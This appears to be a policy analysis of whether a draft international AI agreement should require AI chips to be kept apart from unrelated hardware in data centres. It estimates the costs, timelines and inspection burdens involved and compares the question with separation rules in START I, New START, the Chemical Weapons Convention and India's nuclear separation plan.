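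Meta's campus across the road has five conventional buildings with 2.5 million square feet of space and seven weatherproof tents with another 1.3 million, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. Meta put up the tents to deploy hardware quickly. Older halls stand beside newer ones designed for GPUs. The older halls might hold Meta's ordinary servers, AI chips or both, but the description doesn't establish which, so an inspector would have to go inside to find out.

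Cloud regions are an even weaker guide. Microsoft has more than 400 data centres in 70 regions, an average of about six per region. In a region with six buildings, all the GPUs could be in one while the other five contain only ordinary servers. Anyone counting regions with GPUs would class the whole region as mixed, even though every building in it might satisfy a separation rule.

### How many chips researchers have located

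A global count of mixed buildings would first require the locations of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but Epoch's publications suggest that this claim combines figures from two dates. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the 15% figure for November 2025, when 13 large American sites held 2.5 million of about 15 million H100-equivalents. The 20.2 million total is from March 2026, when Epoch's catalogue covered 5.2 million H100-equivalents, or 26%, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Both totals measure computing capacity rather than the number of physical chips.

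Coverage has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% of global AI computing capacity, across 86 sites, in September 2026. Epoch's latest estimate, for 6 November 2026, is 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%, which is wide partly because nobody knows the exact world total. Even at the top of that range, more than a fifth of the capacity would be at sites outside the catalogue.

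Epoch AI can trace more chips to an owner than to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a company. Epoch estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five also run large numbers of ordinary servers, so most AI capacity belongs to companies that could house the two together, though ownership doesn't show that they do.

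The catalogue doesn't show how common mixing is, because Epoch counts only the AI chips at each site. An AI-only building would have the same AI capacity in the database as a building that housed the same number of GPUs alongside many bank servers. Epoch also treats buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they have the same hardware owner or operator, so its "data centre" can be larger than the facility an inspector visits.

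The choice of sites also favours AI-only facilities. Epoch mostly includes data centres that began operating in 2024 or later, because it wants to cover sites designed for AI, and it misses many sites below 100 megawatts. It therefore underrepresents older cloud buildings and university machine rooms, where AI chips are more likely to sit alongside unrelated hardware.

A few huge campuses hold a substantial part of the world's AI capacity. Epoch AI lists 96 data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of computing power. Four campuses built for AI account for 3.4 gigawatts of that, or 23%: Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta. If the catalogue covers 45% of global capacity, these four hold very roughly a tenth of the world's total, using power as a stand-in for computing speed. This suggests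 that a separation rule would change little for a large number of AI chips.

Most of the catalogued sites are in the United States, which leaves a serious gap for an agreement that depends equally on China. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million H100-equivalents to China. Epoch has studied one large Chinese site, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimates its AI capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, or about 78,000 H100-equivalents. One site is too few to show whether Chinese companies mix their hardware more or less than American ones.

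### AI's share of electricity

Electricity figures cover ordinary data centres as well as AI sites, so they better indicate how much other computing there is. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the total rose by 17% that year. Enlit World, an energy news site, reports that the IEA found a 50% increase for AI-focused data centres.

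These growth rates limit how large the AI share can be. Let *s* be the share of AI-focused data centres in 2024, and *g* the growth of all the others in 2025. Then:

0.5*s* + *g*(1 − *s*) = 0.17

If consumption at the other data centres didn't grow, *s* is 34%, and the AI-focused share in 2025 is 1.5 × 34% ÷ 1.17, or about 44%. If their consumption grew by 5%, the 2025 share is 34%, and if it grew by 10%, the share is 22%. So AI-focused data centres probably used between a fifth and just under half of the electricity in 2025. They could have used more only if consumption at the other sites fell.

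The IEA projects that consumption at AI-focused sites will triple by 2030 while total consumption roughly doubles. Their share of the total would then be about one and a half times as large as in 2025. A 2025 share of 34% would become 52%.

Figures that divide data centres into AI-focused and ordinary ones may count AI chips in an ordinary cloud building as ordinary hardware, and general-purpose servers in an AI-focused building as AI hardware. Two countries could have the same split even if one kept all its AI chips in AI-only buildings and the other kept a tenth of them in mixed ones. For a separation rule, the useful statistic would be the share of AI chips whose building also contains a substantial amount of unrelated hardware. The growth of AI-focused sites suggests that this share is falling, but the number of mixed buildings could still rise as owners add GPUs to existing data centres.

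### Types of facility

The evidence for the word "often" in the draft's notes is stronger for campuses than for buildings. The table sorts facilities by the closest level at which AI chips are probably housed with unrelated hardware. It leaves out the host processors inside AI servers. The last two rows describe arrangements that a treaty would have to deal with, but give no estimate of how common they are.

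| Type of facility | Example | Where AI chips meet unrelated hardware | Degree of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI campus with its own CPU and storage building | Microsoft's Fairwater, Wisconsin | Perhaps nowhere, if the support building serves only AI | Low |
| Campus with AI and cloud computing | Google's sites around Columbus | Campus; possibly also building | Medium to high; about half the capacity is for AI |
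| Campus with AI and cryptocurrency mining | Lake Mariner, New York | Campus; possibly also building | Medium to high |
| Cloud data centre with added AI chips | Some of Microsoft's existing data centres | Building; possibly also hall | High, but the number of such buildings is unknown |
| Supercomputer with CPU and GPU sections | Perlmutter, California | Hall, network and storage | High |
| Colocation site with several tenants | A building where a bank and an AI company rent space | Building or hall, depending on the tenants | From none to high |
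| University machine room | Three AI servers beside email and library systems | Room; possibly also rack | High |

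## Moving AI chips into separate facilities

A state can separate the hardware in a mixed facility without putting up a new building. It can fence off the AI chips where they stand, give them their own hall, or require separation only in future data centres. Constructing a new building for a medium-sized cluster costs tens of millions of dollars and usually takes more than a year, but the draft agreement gives states 120 days to consolidate their chips.

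Whether the cheaper options would satisfy Article V depends on what "facility" means, which Scher and colleagues don't define. Scher and Thiergart describe data centres as "the buildings, or parts of buildings" that mainly house computers. If "facility" is read the same way, a state could declare one hall, or even one cage, and treat the rest of the building as a different facility.

### Five ways to separate the hardware

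| Option | What moves | What the owner builds | Likely time | What becomes easier to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked cage | AI servers, within their hall | Mesh walls, locks, cameras, electricity meters | Weeks | Counting the chips and controlling access to them |
| Separate hall | AI servers or other hardware, within the building | Sometimes new power and cooling equipment | Two or three months, or nine and more with new switchgear | Also power and heat readings |
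| Separate building on the campus | AI servers or other hardware | A building, often with new transformers | One to two years | Also network measurements and shutdown |
| Separate site | AI servers or other hardware | A building, a power supply and fibre links | 18 to 30 months in the United States | Much the same |
| New construction only | Nothing | Nothing at existing sites | About four years, as old chips wear out | Nothing at first |

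The times for a cage, and for a hall that already has enough power, are rough estimates.

Colocation companies keep their tenants' machines apart with cages, which are steel-mesh enclosures with their own locks. Five thousand H100s fit in 625 eight-chip servers, or about 156 racks of four servers each. At three square metres per rack, including aisles, a square cage around them needs less than 90 metres of mesh. Inspectors could film the doors and compare every server inside with the register, but they would still have to check that the servers outside the cage contain no AI chips.

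A cage can also help with power accounting if the racks inside it have their own circuits, because the owner can then meter them separately from the bank's servers outside the cage. This weakens Scher and Thiergart's argument for AI-only buildings, which relies on power readings for a whole building. However, inspectors would have to trace the cables to check that no unmetered circuit also feeds the cage.

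A separate hall has fewer cables to trace, and the heat leaving it comes only from the AI servers and their supporting hardware. If a separate building has its own transformers and network connection, inspectors can also cut its power or record its traffic without involving neighbouring buildings.

Moving the AI chips to another site adds little further benefit. It might make them easier to identify by satellite, but Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to locate data centres only down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A remote site could be worse for inspectors. Article V suggests they should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, which may rule out some places with cheap power.

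A rule that applied only to new construction would be the least disruptive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on data-centre economics, assumes that owners replace AI chips every four years. At that rate, half the AI chips in a country's mixed sites would be gone after two years, if their ages are evenly spread and every replacement goes into an AI-only building. But owners may keep old chips for longer under an agreement that limits the production of new ones. The rule would also have to cover new AI servers in existing halls, since owners can free up power there by replacing their ordinary servers.

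### Separation rules in government clouds

The US Department of Defense already requires cloud companies to keep some of its data on physically separate hardware. Its Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide sorts data into impact levels, and Level 5 covers the more sensitive unclassified data, including data from unclassified national security systems. At this level, cloud companies can use software to separate the department's data from that of other federal agencies, but the guide has required physical separation from everyone else's data, including that of state governments and the public.

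Companies have met this requirement in very different ways. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Department of Defense. In its other government regions, which also serve state and local governments, a Level 5 customer can rent whole physical servers and encrypt its stored data with keys it controls. "Physical separation" can therefore mean separating anything from a single server to a group of data centres. If a treaty used the phrase without specifying the scale, owners would have an incentive to separate only individual servers.

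Renting a whole server helps the department protect its data from other customers, but it does almost nothing for a treaty inspector, who wants fewer unrelated machines in the building. The government rules are therefore good evidence that companies can dedicate hardware to one purpose and prove it to an auditor, but weaker evidence that they could move unrelated machines out of a mixed building.

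In 2013 Amazon won a contract, reportedly worth $600 million, to build a separate cloud for the CIA, and the cloud opened in 2014. That was quick, but Amazon was installing new equipment for a willing customer and did not have to move a working cluster or persuade other tenants to leave.

Prices give at best a rough idea of what physical separation costs. Amazon's list price for one common virtual server, the m5.large, has been about 12 cents an hour in its physically separate government region and just under 10 cents in Virginia, a difference of roughly a quarter. The price has been about 11 cents in Northern California, where Amazon has no obligation to separate its hardware, so part of the gap may reflect location. The government price also has to cover extra security certification and restrictions on who may work there. Physical separation alone therefore probably adds less than a quarter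 to the price of computing.

### The cost of moving 5,000 H100s

Suppose a mixed site holds 5,000 H100s and 10 megawatts of ordinary servers. Scher and colleagues put an H100's power draw at 700 watts, so the chips alone would draw 3.5 megawatts. Multiplying by 1.74, Epoch AI's ratio to account for the rest of the computing equipment, brings the total to 6.1 megawatts. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip server at 10.2 kilowatts, so 625 of them would draw 6.4 megawatts. A reasonable estimate for the AI servers is therefore about 6 megawatts, excluding cooling.

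The draft's appendix allows the largest data centres to stay where they are and requires small clusters to move, but it has no rule for a site of this size.

Building costs vary widely by location. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*, which summarises Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026), gives $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt in the United States and Canada, excluding the chips. At those rates, a six-megawatt building would cost $53 million to $140 million. UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026* reports a construction consultancy's local benchmarks of $10.51 million per megawatt in Dallas and $15.01 million in Silicon Valley. For mainland China, TechNode Global reports $5.6 million to $8.6 million per megawatt, or $34 million to $52 million for six megawatts.

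With the American benchmarks, a move to a new building would cost roughly this much:

| Item | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New 6-megawatt building | $10.51 to $15.01 a watt | $63–90 million |
| Packing, transport, cabling and breakage | Assumption: 5% of the chips' 2025 price of $156 million | $8 million |
| Lost computing during the move | Assumptions: each server is off for a week, a chip earns $2 an hour, and owners sell 70% of the hours | $1.2 million |
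| Total | | $72–99 million |

The total is between 46% and 64% of the cost of the chips. This is probably too low for such a small building, because the benchmarks describe a 60-megawatt project. Turner & Townsend, the consultancy behind the benchmarks, also notes in its cost data that costs can differ by up to 15% for facilities with several clients, and that liquid cooling adds 7% to 10%. H100 servers can run on air cooling, but an owner who expects to install newer chips later would probably pay for liquid cooling.

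Electricity matters less than the building because the chips use about the same amount wherever they are, so its cost changes only if the new site pays a different price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 50% increase in electricity prices would reduce the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt American AI data centre by $221 million. Scaled down to 6 megawatts, that is about $13 million. The equipment that delivers the power is a bigger concern. CRE Daily puts it at 21% of the cost of building on a new site, three times as much as the land.

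Moving AI chips away from the machines they work with adds some delay, but usually not much. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back through optical fibre. If an AI agent used tools 200 times during a task, running those tools on servers 100 kilometres away would add a fifth of a second. A program that reads 100,000 small files one after another would be delayed by 100 seconds at that distance, so engineers would have to rewrite it or keep a copy of the files near the chips. On a campus, where the distance is a kilometre or less, both delays are at least a hundred times shorter.

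Moving large amounts of data takes more planning. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes 22 hours to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second. Owners can pay for faster links, but these could interfere with Scher and Thiergart's preferred check, which limits the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. Under that limit, the chips can be used to answer questions in text but can't contribute to a large training run elsewhere. If the chips move but their data stays in the old building, the owner will have good reasons to want a faster link than inspectors would like. It would be better to move the storage with the chips, if the definition of ancillary hardware allows it.

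Moving the AI chips out can also leave power unused in the original building. Their 156 racks drew nearly 39 kilowatts each, or about 6 megawatts in total. If the owner replaces them with ordinary racks at 10 kilowatts each, these will use only 1.6 megawatts, and the other 4.4 will go unused unless the building has floor space elsewhere for more racks. Another AI company could use all 6 megawatts, but then the building would be mixed again. If the new AI building is on the same campus, the owner may be able to send the spare power there, which is a strong reason to prefer the campus to a distant site.

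### Moving the other hardware instead

The owner in this example could leave the H100s in place and move the ordinary servers. Assuming each ordinary server draws 500 watts, the owner would have to move 20,000 of them, which draw 10 megawatts in total, compared with 625 AI servers. A new building for the ordinary servers would cost $105 million to $150 million, so moving the AI chips is cheaper.

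In a building where AI uses most of the power, moving the ordinary servers out would cost less than moving the AI chips. If AI chips and their equipment use 16 of the building's 20 megawatts, a new building would cost $42 million to $60 million for the ordinary servers, compared with $168 million to $240 million for the AI chips and their equipment. Article V allows either move, and owners would presumably choose whichever group needs less power.

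Cloud companies have another reason to move the ordinary work. They can copy customers' programs and data to another region, switch the customers over and then retire the old servers, all without transporting any machines. A colocation tenant that owns its machines and has years left on its lease can't do this. A bank would also want to test its payment system at the new site before closing the old one.

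The draft's transfer rules also favour moving the ordinary servers rather than the AI chips, because only AI chips require notice and approval. Inspectors would still have to watch the move, because somebody could hide a few AI servers among the 20,000 servers leaving the building.

The draft says little about who would pay. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could bring chips together by using its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation. If it used the same power to separate AI chips from other hardware, taxpayers would bear much of the cost.

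### The 120-day deadline

The 120-day deadline (about 17 weeks) applies to consolidation, not separation, so a state could meet it by declaring its mixed sites and then separate the hardware later. If a treaty applied the deadline to separation, only a cage or an available hall would be realistic for most owners.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large American AI data centre takes 18 months from announcement or the start of construction to first operation if it generates its own power, and 30 months if it waits for a grid connection. These estimates exclude the earlier time spent finding land and getting permission to use it. The averages in their data were 13 and 25 months, but the researchers adjusted them upwards because the sample favoured unusually fast projects and queues for grid connections are growing. Their average for Germany is 42 months. OpenAI's site in Abilene,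 Texas, one of the fastest, took 13 to 16 months, depending on the starting point.

A 6-megawatt building would be much smaller than the 100-megawatt data centre in the model, so builders could put up the walls faster, but they would still need the same kinds of electrical equipment. According to CRE Daily, delivery takes 38 to 63 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear, 60 to 100 weeks for generators and 68 to 113 weeks for pad-mounted transformers. Even the shortest delivery time is more than twice the deadline, so a state could meet the deadline only with equipment already in stock.

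Grid connections are just as slow. UA.News reports that more than half of the industry professionals in a 2026 survey said a utility connection typically takes one to two years, and nearly a third said it takes longer. The Russian trade article *Совокупная мощность строящихся ЦОД в мире удвоилась всего за год*, from ServerNews, gives an average of about four and a half years worldwide and two years and eight months in Asia and the Pacific. These figures are hard to reconcile, but all are far longer than 120 days.

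Renting empty space would be quicker, but the United States has little of it. Pascus (2026), in *Texas Poised to Overtake Virginia as America’s Data Center Development Capital*, reports a vacancy rate of 1% for 2025. Developers had already committed 92% of the capacity under construction. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, puts vacancy in the main American markets at 1.4% of 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026. That is about 150 megawatts, enough for about 25 clusters of 5,000 H100s. Much of this space is probably in buildings with other tenants, so the chips might end up in another mixed facility. The shortage is less severe in Asia and the Pacific, where the vacancy rate is 10.9%, according to ServerNews.

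These figures come from a boom that the agreement would help to end. A ban on large training runs would leave some AI-only data centres with idle chips, and developers would probably abandon some of the 35 gigawatts that Pascus reports as under development in North America. If 1% of that became available in finished buildings, it would be enough for 58 clusters of this size. A state that had to separate its hardware should therefore look for space in existing AI data centres before building anything.

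Switching the chips off until a new building was ready would be very expensive. On the assumptions in the table, 5,000 H100s earn $168,000 a day. If they stood idle from day 120 until month 18, their owner would lose about $72 million. If the new building had to wait 30 months for a grid connection, the loss would be about $133 million, and the idle time could cost more than the building. Letting the chips keep working under monitoring in the mixed facility would be far cheaper, but it would also show that inspectors could manage without separation for a year or two.

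Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consolidation could take longer than finding the chips, because the receiving facilities may need more capacity. They and *If Anyone Builds It* both mention staged deadlines as an alternative, with 10 days for data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. A deadline for separation would have to depend more on the work required than on the number of chips. Owners might get three months to build a cage and three years to build a data centre. Extra time also gives a state more opportunity to hide chips, as Scher and colleagues say of staged consolidation.

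### Checking the move itself

AI chips are easiest to divert while they are being moved, so the Coalition Technical Body must receive 14 days' notice of each transfer and approve it before it starts. Inspectors may watch the transfer, and states must let them into transport hubs. The Body can also demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held the chips at each stage. If the chips cross a border, both governments must agree the route, custody and receipt with the Body. In an emergency, a state can move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

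The custody records are important because the register is updated only every 90 days, so chips that move the day after an update could be listed at their old address for nearly three months.

The draft doesn't set out the steps of an observed transfer, but inspectors could start at the old site by matching each server's serial numbers with the register and putting a numbered seal on it. They would then watch the loading, check the seals on arrival and compare the serial numbers again. Afterwards they would search the old hall for AI servers that should have left. They would need to check every server rather than a sample, because three missing servers out of 625 would hold 24 H100s, more than the threshold for a covered cluster.

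If each server takes 15 minutes to check at each end of the move, 625 servers need about 310 hours. Four inspectors could do that in ten working days. This is manageable for one site, but many owners would be moving their chips in the same 120 days, while inspectors were also checking the first registers. A separation rule with the same deadline would add to the inspectors' workload.

Article V requires notice of "any planned transfer" but doesn't say whether this includes moves within a site. If it doesn't, chips could move from a monitored hall to an unmonitored one in the same building without notice, which would defeat the purpose of separating them. The notice rule should apply whenever a chip crosses the boundary of the cage, hall or building that the state has declared. An owner filling a new cage rack by rack should be able to give one notice for the whole job.

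### Small owners

Consolidation and separation conflict most clearly for small owners. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments offer tax incentives or infrastructure support to universities and small start-ups that put their chips in large data centres. Alternatively, governments could provide cheap computing themselves, so that these institutions don't need to own chips. Scher and colleagues add that governments could buy the chips, or subsidise electricity for owners who move them to monitored facilities and keep using them remotely.

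None of these incentives depends on what else is in the receiving building. A university would probably choose the nearest or cheapest data centre that accepted its chips, which is likely to be a colocation site. If that site had no AI chips before, the subsidy would create a new mixed facility. If a hundred universities did the same, inspectors could face dozens of large mixed buildings instead of a hundred small machine rooms. Each building would be harder to search than a machine room, where an inspector can look at every computer in an afternoon.

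Governments could avoid this by paying the subsidy only when the chips go to an AI-only facility or a declared AI hall. A single 6-megawatt hall could hold all 4,800 chips from 200 universities with 24 H100s each. Inspectors would then have one place to watch, although they would first have to oversee 200 small moves.

Some universities would have reasonable objections. A hospital's researchers may not be allowed to send patient records to another site, and an engineering department may need its chips next to the instruments that produce its data. For these universities, a government could pay for a locked cage and a meter on campus, and accept that inspectors will have to visit. Or it could buy back enough chips to bring the cluster down to 16 H100-equivalents, at which point the university no longer has to use a declared facility.

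## How arms control treaties handled sites with mixed purposes

Arms inspectors have often had to deal with sites that serve more than one purpose. A launch site can hold both rockets for launching satellites and missiles for war, and a chemical plant can make medicines alongside an ingredient of mustard gas. Some treaties required states to separate military from civilian items, while others had inspectors check the mixed site. Scher and colleagues cite one of these treaties, START I, as the precedent for their separation clause, but they describe it incorrectly.

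| Case | What shared a site | Why this was a problem | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I (1991), space launches | Missiles for satellites and missiles for war | The same missile could do both jobs, and inspectors had no access to launch sites | Distance from missile bases, and limits on numbers | Fewer choices of launch site |
| START I, bombers | Bombers with different weapons | Some counted as ten warheads, some as one, some as none | Separate air bases | Less freedom in basing aircraft |
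| New START (2010), bombers | Nuclear and non-nuclear bombers | Only the nuclear ones counted | Separate air bases, with an exception during conversion | Smaller, because of the exception |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Declared plants and unrelated plants | The neighbours had trade secrets, but could also hide production | Inspection of the site as it stood | Up to four days of disruption per inspection |
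| India's separation plan (2006) | Civilian and military nuclear work | India would not admit inspectors to military work | Sorting facilities into two lists | A closed research reactor, and eight power reactors outside inspection |

### The launch-site clause in START I

START I limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. Article IV provides that space launch facilities "shall not overlap" bases for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), according to the full text in the US State Department's *START Treaty*. Scher and colleagues describe a broader rule that keeps ICBMs away from space launch facilities, and they cite Article III, which covers how to count weapons.

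The treaty even lists launch sites among the places where a state may keep ICBMs that are not deployed. Both governments accepted that old missiles were an economical way to put satellites into orbit, so they limited the practice instead of banning it:

- Each state could have five launch sites of this kind.
- The sites could have 20 missile launchers between them, including at most ten silos and mobile launchers. The treaty's joint commission later modified this limit.
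- No site could hold more missiles than it had launchers, although most missiles of retired types were exempt.
- Each site had to be at least 100 kilometres from ICBM bases and from the areas where mobile missiles operated.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a copy of the American government's commentary, explains that the limits on numbers were meant to prevent breakout, since a missile that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex*, a silo at a launch site didn't count as a deployed launcher, so it fell outside the limit of 1,600. The distance rule made it harder to use the missiles at launch sites to reload empty silos quickly.

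The commentary also notes that inspectors had no right to visit launch sites. The distance rule therefore made up for the lack of inspections, whereas Scher and colleagues want separation to make inspection easier. The clause is a better precedent for Scher and Thiergart's proposal to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military installations.

Two other clauses in Article IV of START I were closer to a separation rule. One restricted where states could keep the large rocket motors for mobile missiles. Inspectors then looked for motors everywhere else. A single motor in the wrong place was a violation, so inspectors did not have to find out what it was for.

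A separation rule could work the same way if it required some buildings to contain no AI chips, because finding one AI server there would prove a violation. But the draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, so an inspector who found an eight-chip server in an ordinary data centre would still have to check whether it was working with other servers.

The other clause applied to maintenance sites for mobile missiles. A state could keep up to two spare missiles and two spare launchers at a site for each type of missile there, but had to store the missiles apart from the launchers. This is similar to putting AI chips in their own cage or hall.

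START I was also stricter about new storage sites than existing ones. Existing sites generally had to be at least 100 kilometres from launchers for the same type of missile, though two Soviet sites could stay closer to the missiles they served. New sites had to be that far from silo bases of every type. This is a useful precedent for a separation rule that is stricter about new data centres than existing ones.

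### Separate bases for bombers

START I's rules on bombers are a stronger precedent for separation, because inspectors could visit the bases. The treaty divided heavy bombers into those with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, those with other nuclear weapons, and those with only non-nuclear weapons. Article V required a separate air base for each group and banned long-range nuclear cruise missiles from the bases of the second and third groups.

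The groups mattered because the treaty counted them differently. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, while a bomber with other nuclear weapons counted as one. Non-nuclear bombers didn't count towards the main limits. If the United States had secretly put long-range nuclear cruise missiles on a bomber from the one-warhead group, the official total would have been nine too low.

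According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the commentary, separate bases were meant to give each side confidence that this wasn't happening. The treaty also required visible differences between the groups, so the base was a second check. The commentary doesn't estimate the rule's cost. The main drawback was probably that an air force could no longer put all its bombers of one type wherever it had room.

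New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, kept part of this rule. According to NTI's *New START Treaty*, neither side could base nuclear and non-nuclear heavy bombers together "unless otherwise agreed by the Parties". The treaty dropped the requirement to separate the two groups of nuclear bombers, probably because it counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead, so confusing the two groups no longer affected the total.

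The treaty's main articles also dropped the 100-kilometre rule for launch sites and the ban on overlap with ICBM bases. According to the preamble, the two governments wanted verification to be simpler and less costly than under START I.

The rule on bombers also had an exception. The US Department of Defense explains that while a state was converting a type of bomber to non-nuclear use, the converted aircraft could share a base with the others until the last one had been converted. The exception mattered because by 2017 the US Air Force had removed the nuclear equipment from 41 of its B-52H bombers and kept the rest nuclear, and nearly all of the active fleet flew from the same two bases.

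Inspectors could handle bases that held both nuclear and converted bombers because New START required the two types to be visibly different and allowed inspections of the converted aircraft. This suggests that a mixed data centre would need less separation if its machines were clearly labelled and inspectors had access to them. But inspectors can see whether a bomber still has its nuclear equipment, and they cannot tell from the outside of an AI server whether it is training a model.

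### Chemical plants that stay where they are

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, doesn't require companies to separate their plants. Its Verification Annex distinguishes a plant from the plant site around it. A plant is a relatively self-contained building or area with production equipment. The plant site is the whole factory complex under one operator, including other plants and shared laboratories, warehouses and offices.

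A chemical site might make thiodiglycol, which is used in inks but can also be turned into mustard gas. The state must declare the site if any plant there makes more than a tonne a year, and inspectors can visit if a plant makes more than ten tonnes. They concentrate on the declared plant, comparing production with the declaration and checking that nobody is making banned chemicals. They may ask to see other parts of the site if something is unclear, such as a pipe leading to the building next door.

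Access to those other parts follows an agreement for the site or, if there is none, the convention's rules on managed access. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking for substances on the convention's lists. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms to see instead of seeing them all. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

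A data-centre agreement could treat the AI hall as the plant and the rest of the building as the plant site. Inspectors would spend most of their time in the hall, but could follow a cable into the bank's server room to check whether it led to more AI chips. The restriction on chemical analysis is a particularly useful model because it lets inspectors answer one question without learning anything else about the neighbour's business. The rule on computers is harder to copy because inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves.

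Inspecting a mixed site under the Chemical Weapons Convention costs much less than moving a plant. Inspections last up to 96 hours at sites like the thiodiglycol works and up to 24 hours at most other industrial sites. Before the pandemic, the convention's inspectors carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, which is good evidence that inspectors can work routinely at mixed commercial sites.

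The evidence is weaker when a government is determined to hide something. Negotiators wrote the managed-access rules for challenge inspections, in which one state demands a search of a suspicious site in another, but no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

Scher and colleagues also cite the convention, but they focus on its 97 declared chemical weapons production facilities, most of which have been verifiably destroyed. Commercial chemical plants are a closer comparison for a mixed data centre, because both have legitimate work that must continue.

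### India's two lists

India's nuclear weapons programme grew out of its civilian research, so the two shared sites and equipment. India wanted to import reactors and uranium, but suppliers wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to check that India used them only for civilian purposes. In July 2005 India agreed with the United States to separate its civilian and military facilities and open the civilian ones to inspection.

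India separated its civilian nuclear facilities from the rest mostly on paper. Its 2006 plan listed 14 of the country's 22 power reactors, including some under construction, as civilian, which would raise the share of reactor capacity under inspection from 19% to 65%. Four of the 14 were already under inspection, and two more were due to come under inspection through a contract with Russia. India placed the other eight under inspection in stages, finishing at the end of 2014, more than nine years after its agreement with the United States.

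India had to move very little to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities. In 2010, it shut down CIRUS, a research reactor that had produced plutonium for its first nuclear test. It also offered to move the French-supplied fuel of a smaller reactor out of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre near Mumbai.

Some sites stayed mixed, such as Tarapur, north of Mumbai, where two power reactors are open to inspection and two others are not. India also agreed to inspections of a reprocessing plant there, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, but only while the plant handles fuel that is under inspection. A cloud company that uses the same servers for AI agents and for payroll might propose a similar arrangement. Inspectors would then need a reliable way to tell when each inspection period began and ended.

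India decided for itself which facilities were civilian, and it kept eight power reactors, the fast breeder reactors and the uranium enrichment plant outside inspection. It also excluded any facility inside a larger site of strategic importance, even if that facility did no military work. If an AI agreement used this test, a state could keep inspectors away from an AI hall by putting a military server room in the same building.

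Critics such as the physicist Zia Mian argued in 2006 that imported fuel for India's civilian reactors would free the country's own uranium for weapons. Separation had left India with uninspected reactors that used the same technology as the inspected ones. The draft AI agreement would not deliberately create a similar split, because every covered cluster must be in a declared facility and only non-AI hardware would move out. But if the agreement defined AI chips too narrowly, chips that can be used for AI could be moved to a building that, like those reactors, is not inspected.

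### How well the comparison applies to chips

AI chips are far more numerous than missiles. In September 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union together had 4,746 deployed long-range missiles and bombers under START I's counting rules. A single medium-sized data centre can hold 5,000 H100s. These chips come in servers of eight, which makes them easier to count, but two servers are enough to reach the draft's threshold and can fit in a van.

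New START's method of identifying weapons would work fairly well for AI chips. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. The draft similarly asks for the serial numbers of chips where they exist. The treaty's limit of 18 inspections a year for each side is poorly suited to data centres, because inspectors would need more than five years to visit each of the 96 large ones in Epoch AI's catalogue once.

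START I dealt with a similar problem by limiting each state to 50 storage and repair sites for missiles, because a fixed number of inspections would verify little if a state could keep adding sites. Neither side had more than ten in 1990, so the limit did not constrain them at first. This precedent supports consolidating AI chips into fewer sites, but it offers little guidance on what else those sites may contain.

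Distance is also a weaker safeguard for chips than for missiles. Moving a missile 100 kilometres and loading it into a silo takes time, and satellites may see it happen, but an owner can send work to AI chips 100 kilometres away with almost no delay. Keeping the chips in a separate building therefore makes it harder to move them unnoticed, but doesn't stop people in the old building from using them remotely.

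The most important difference is that the START I rules mainly helped inspectors check what was where, while Scher and colleagues justify separating AI chips as a way to check how they are used. A bomber stayed in its group until a workshop rebuilt it, and START I banned converting non-nuclear bombers back to nuclear use. An AI chip will never turn into an ordinary CPU either, so separating them can help inspectors count chips. But an AI chip can switch from answering questions to training a model in minutes or less. The precedent therefore supports separation more for counting chips than for checking their use.

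Chemical plants are closer to AI chips in this respect, because some can switch products. However, the operator has to empty and clean the equipment first, and inspectors may still find traces of the old product in a sample. A finished training run leaves no residue on a chip, so inspectors need records made during the run.

Short visits with advance warning would be of little use for the same reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives most industrial sites 120 hours' notice of an inspection. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s would take 2.8 hours to reach their draft agreement's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so they could complete about 40 runs of that size before the inspectors arrived.

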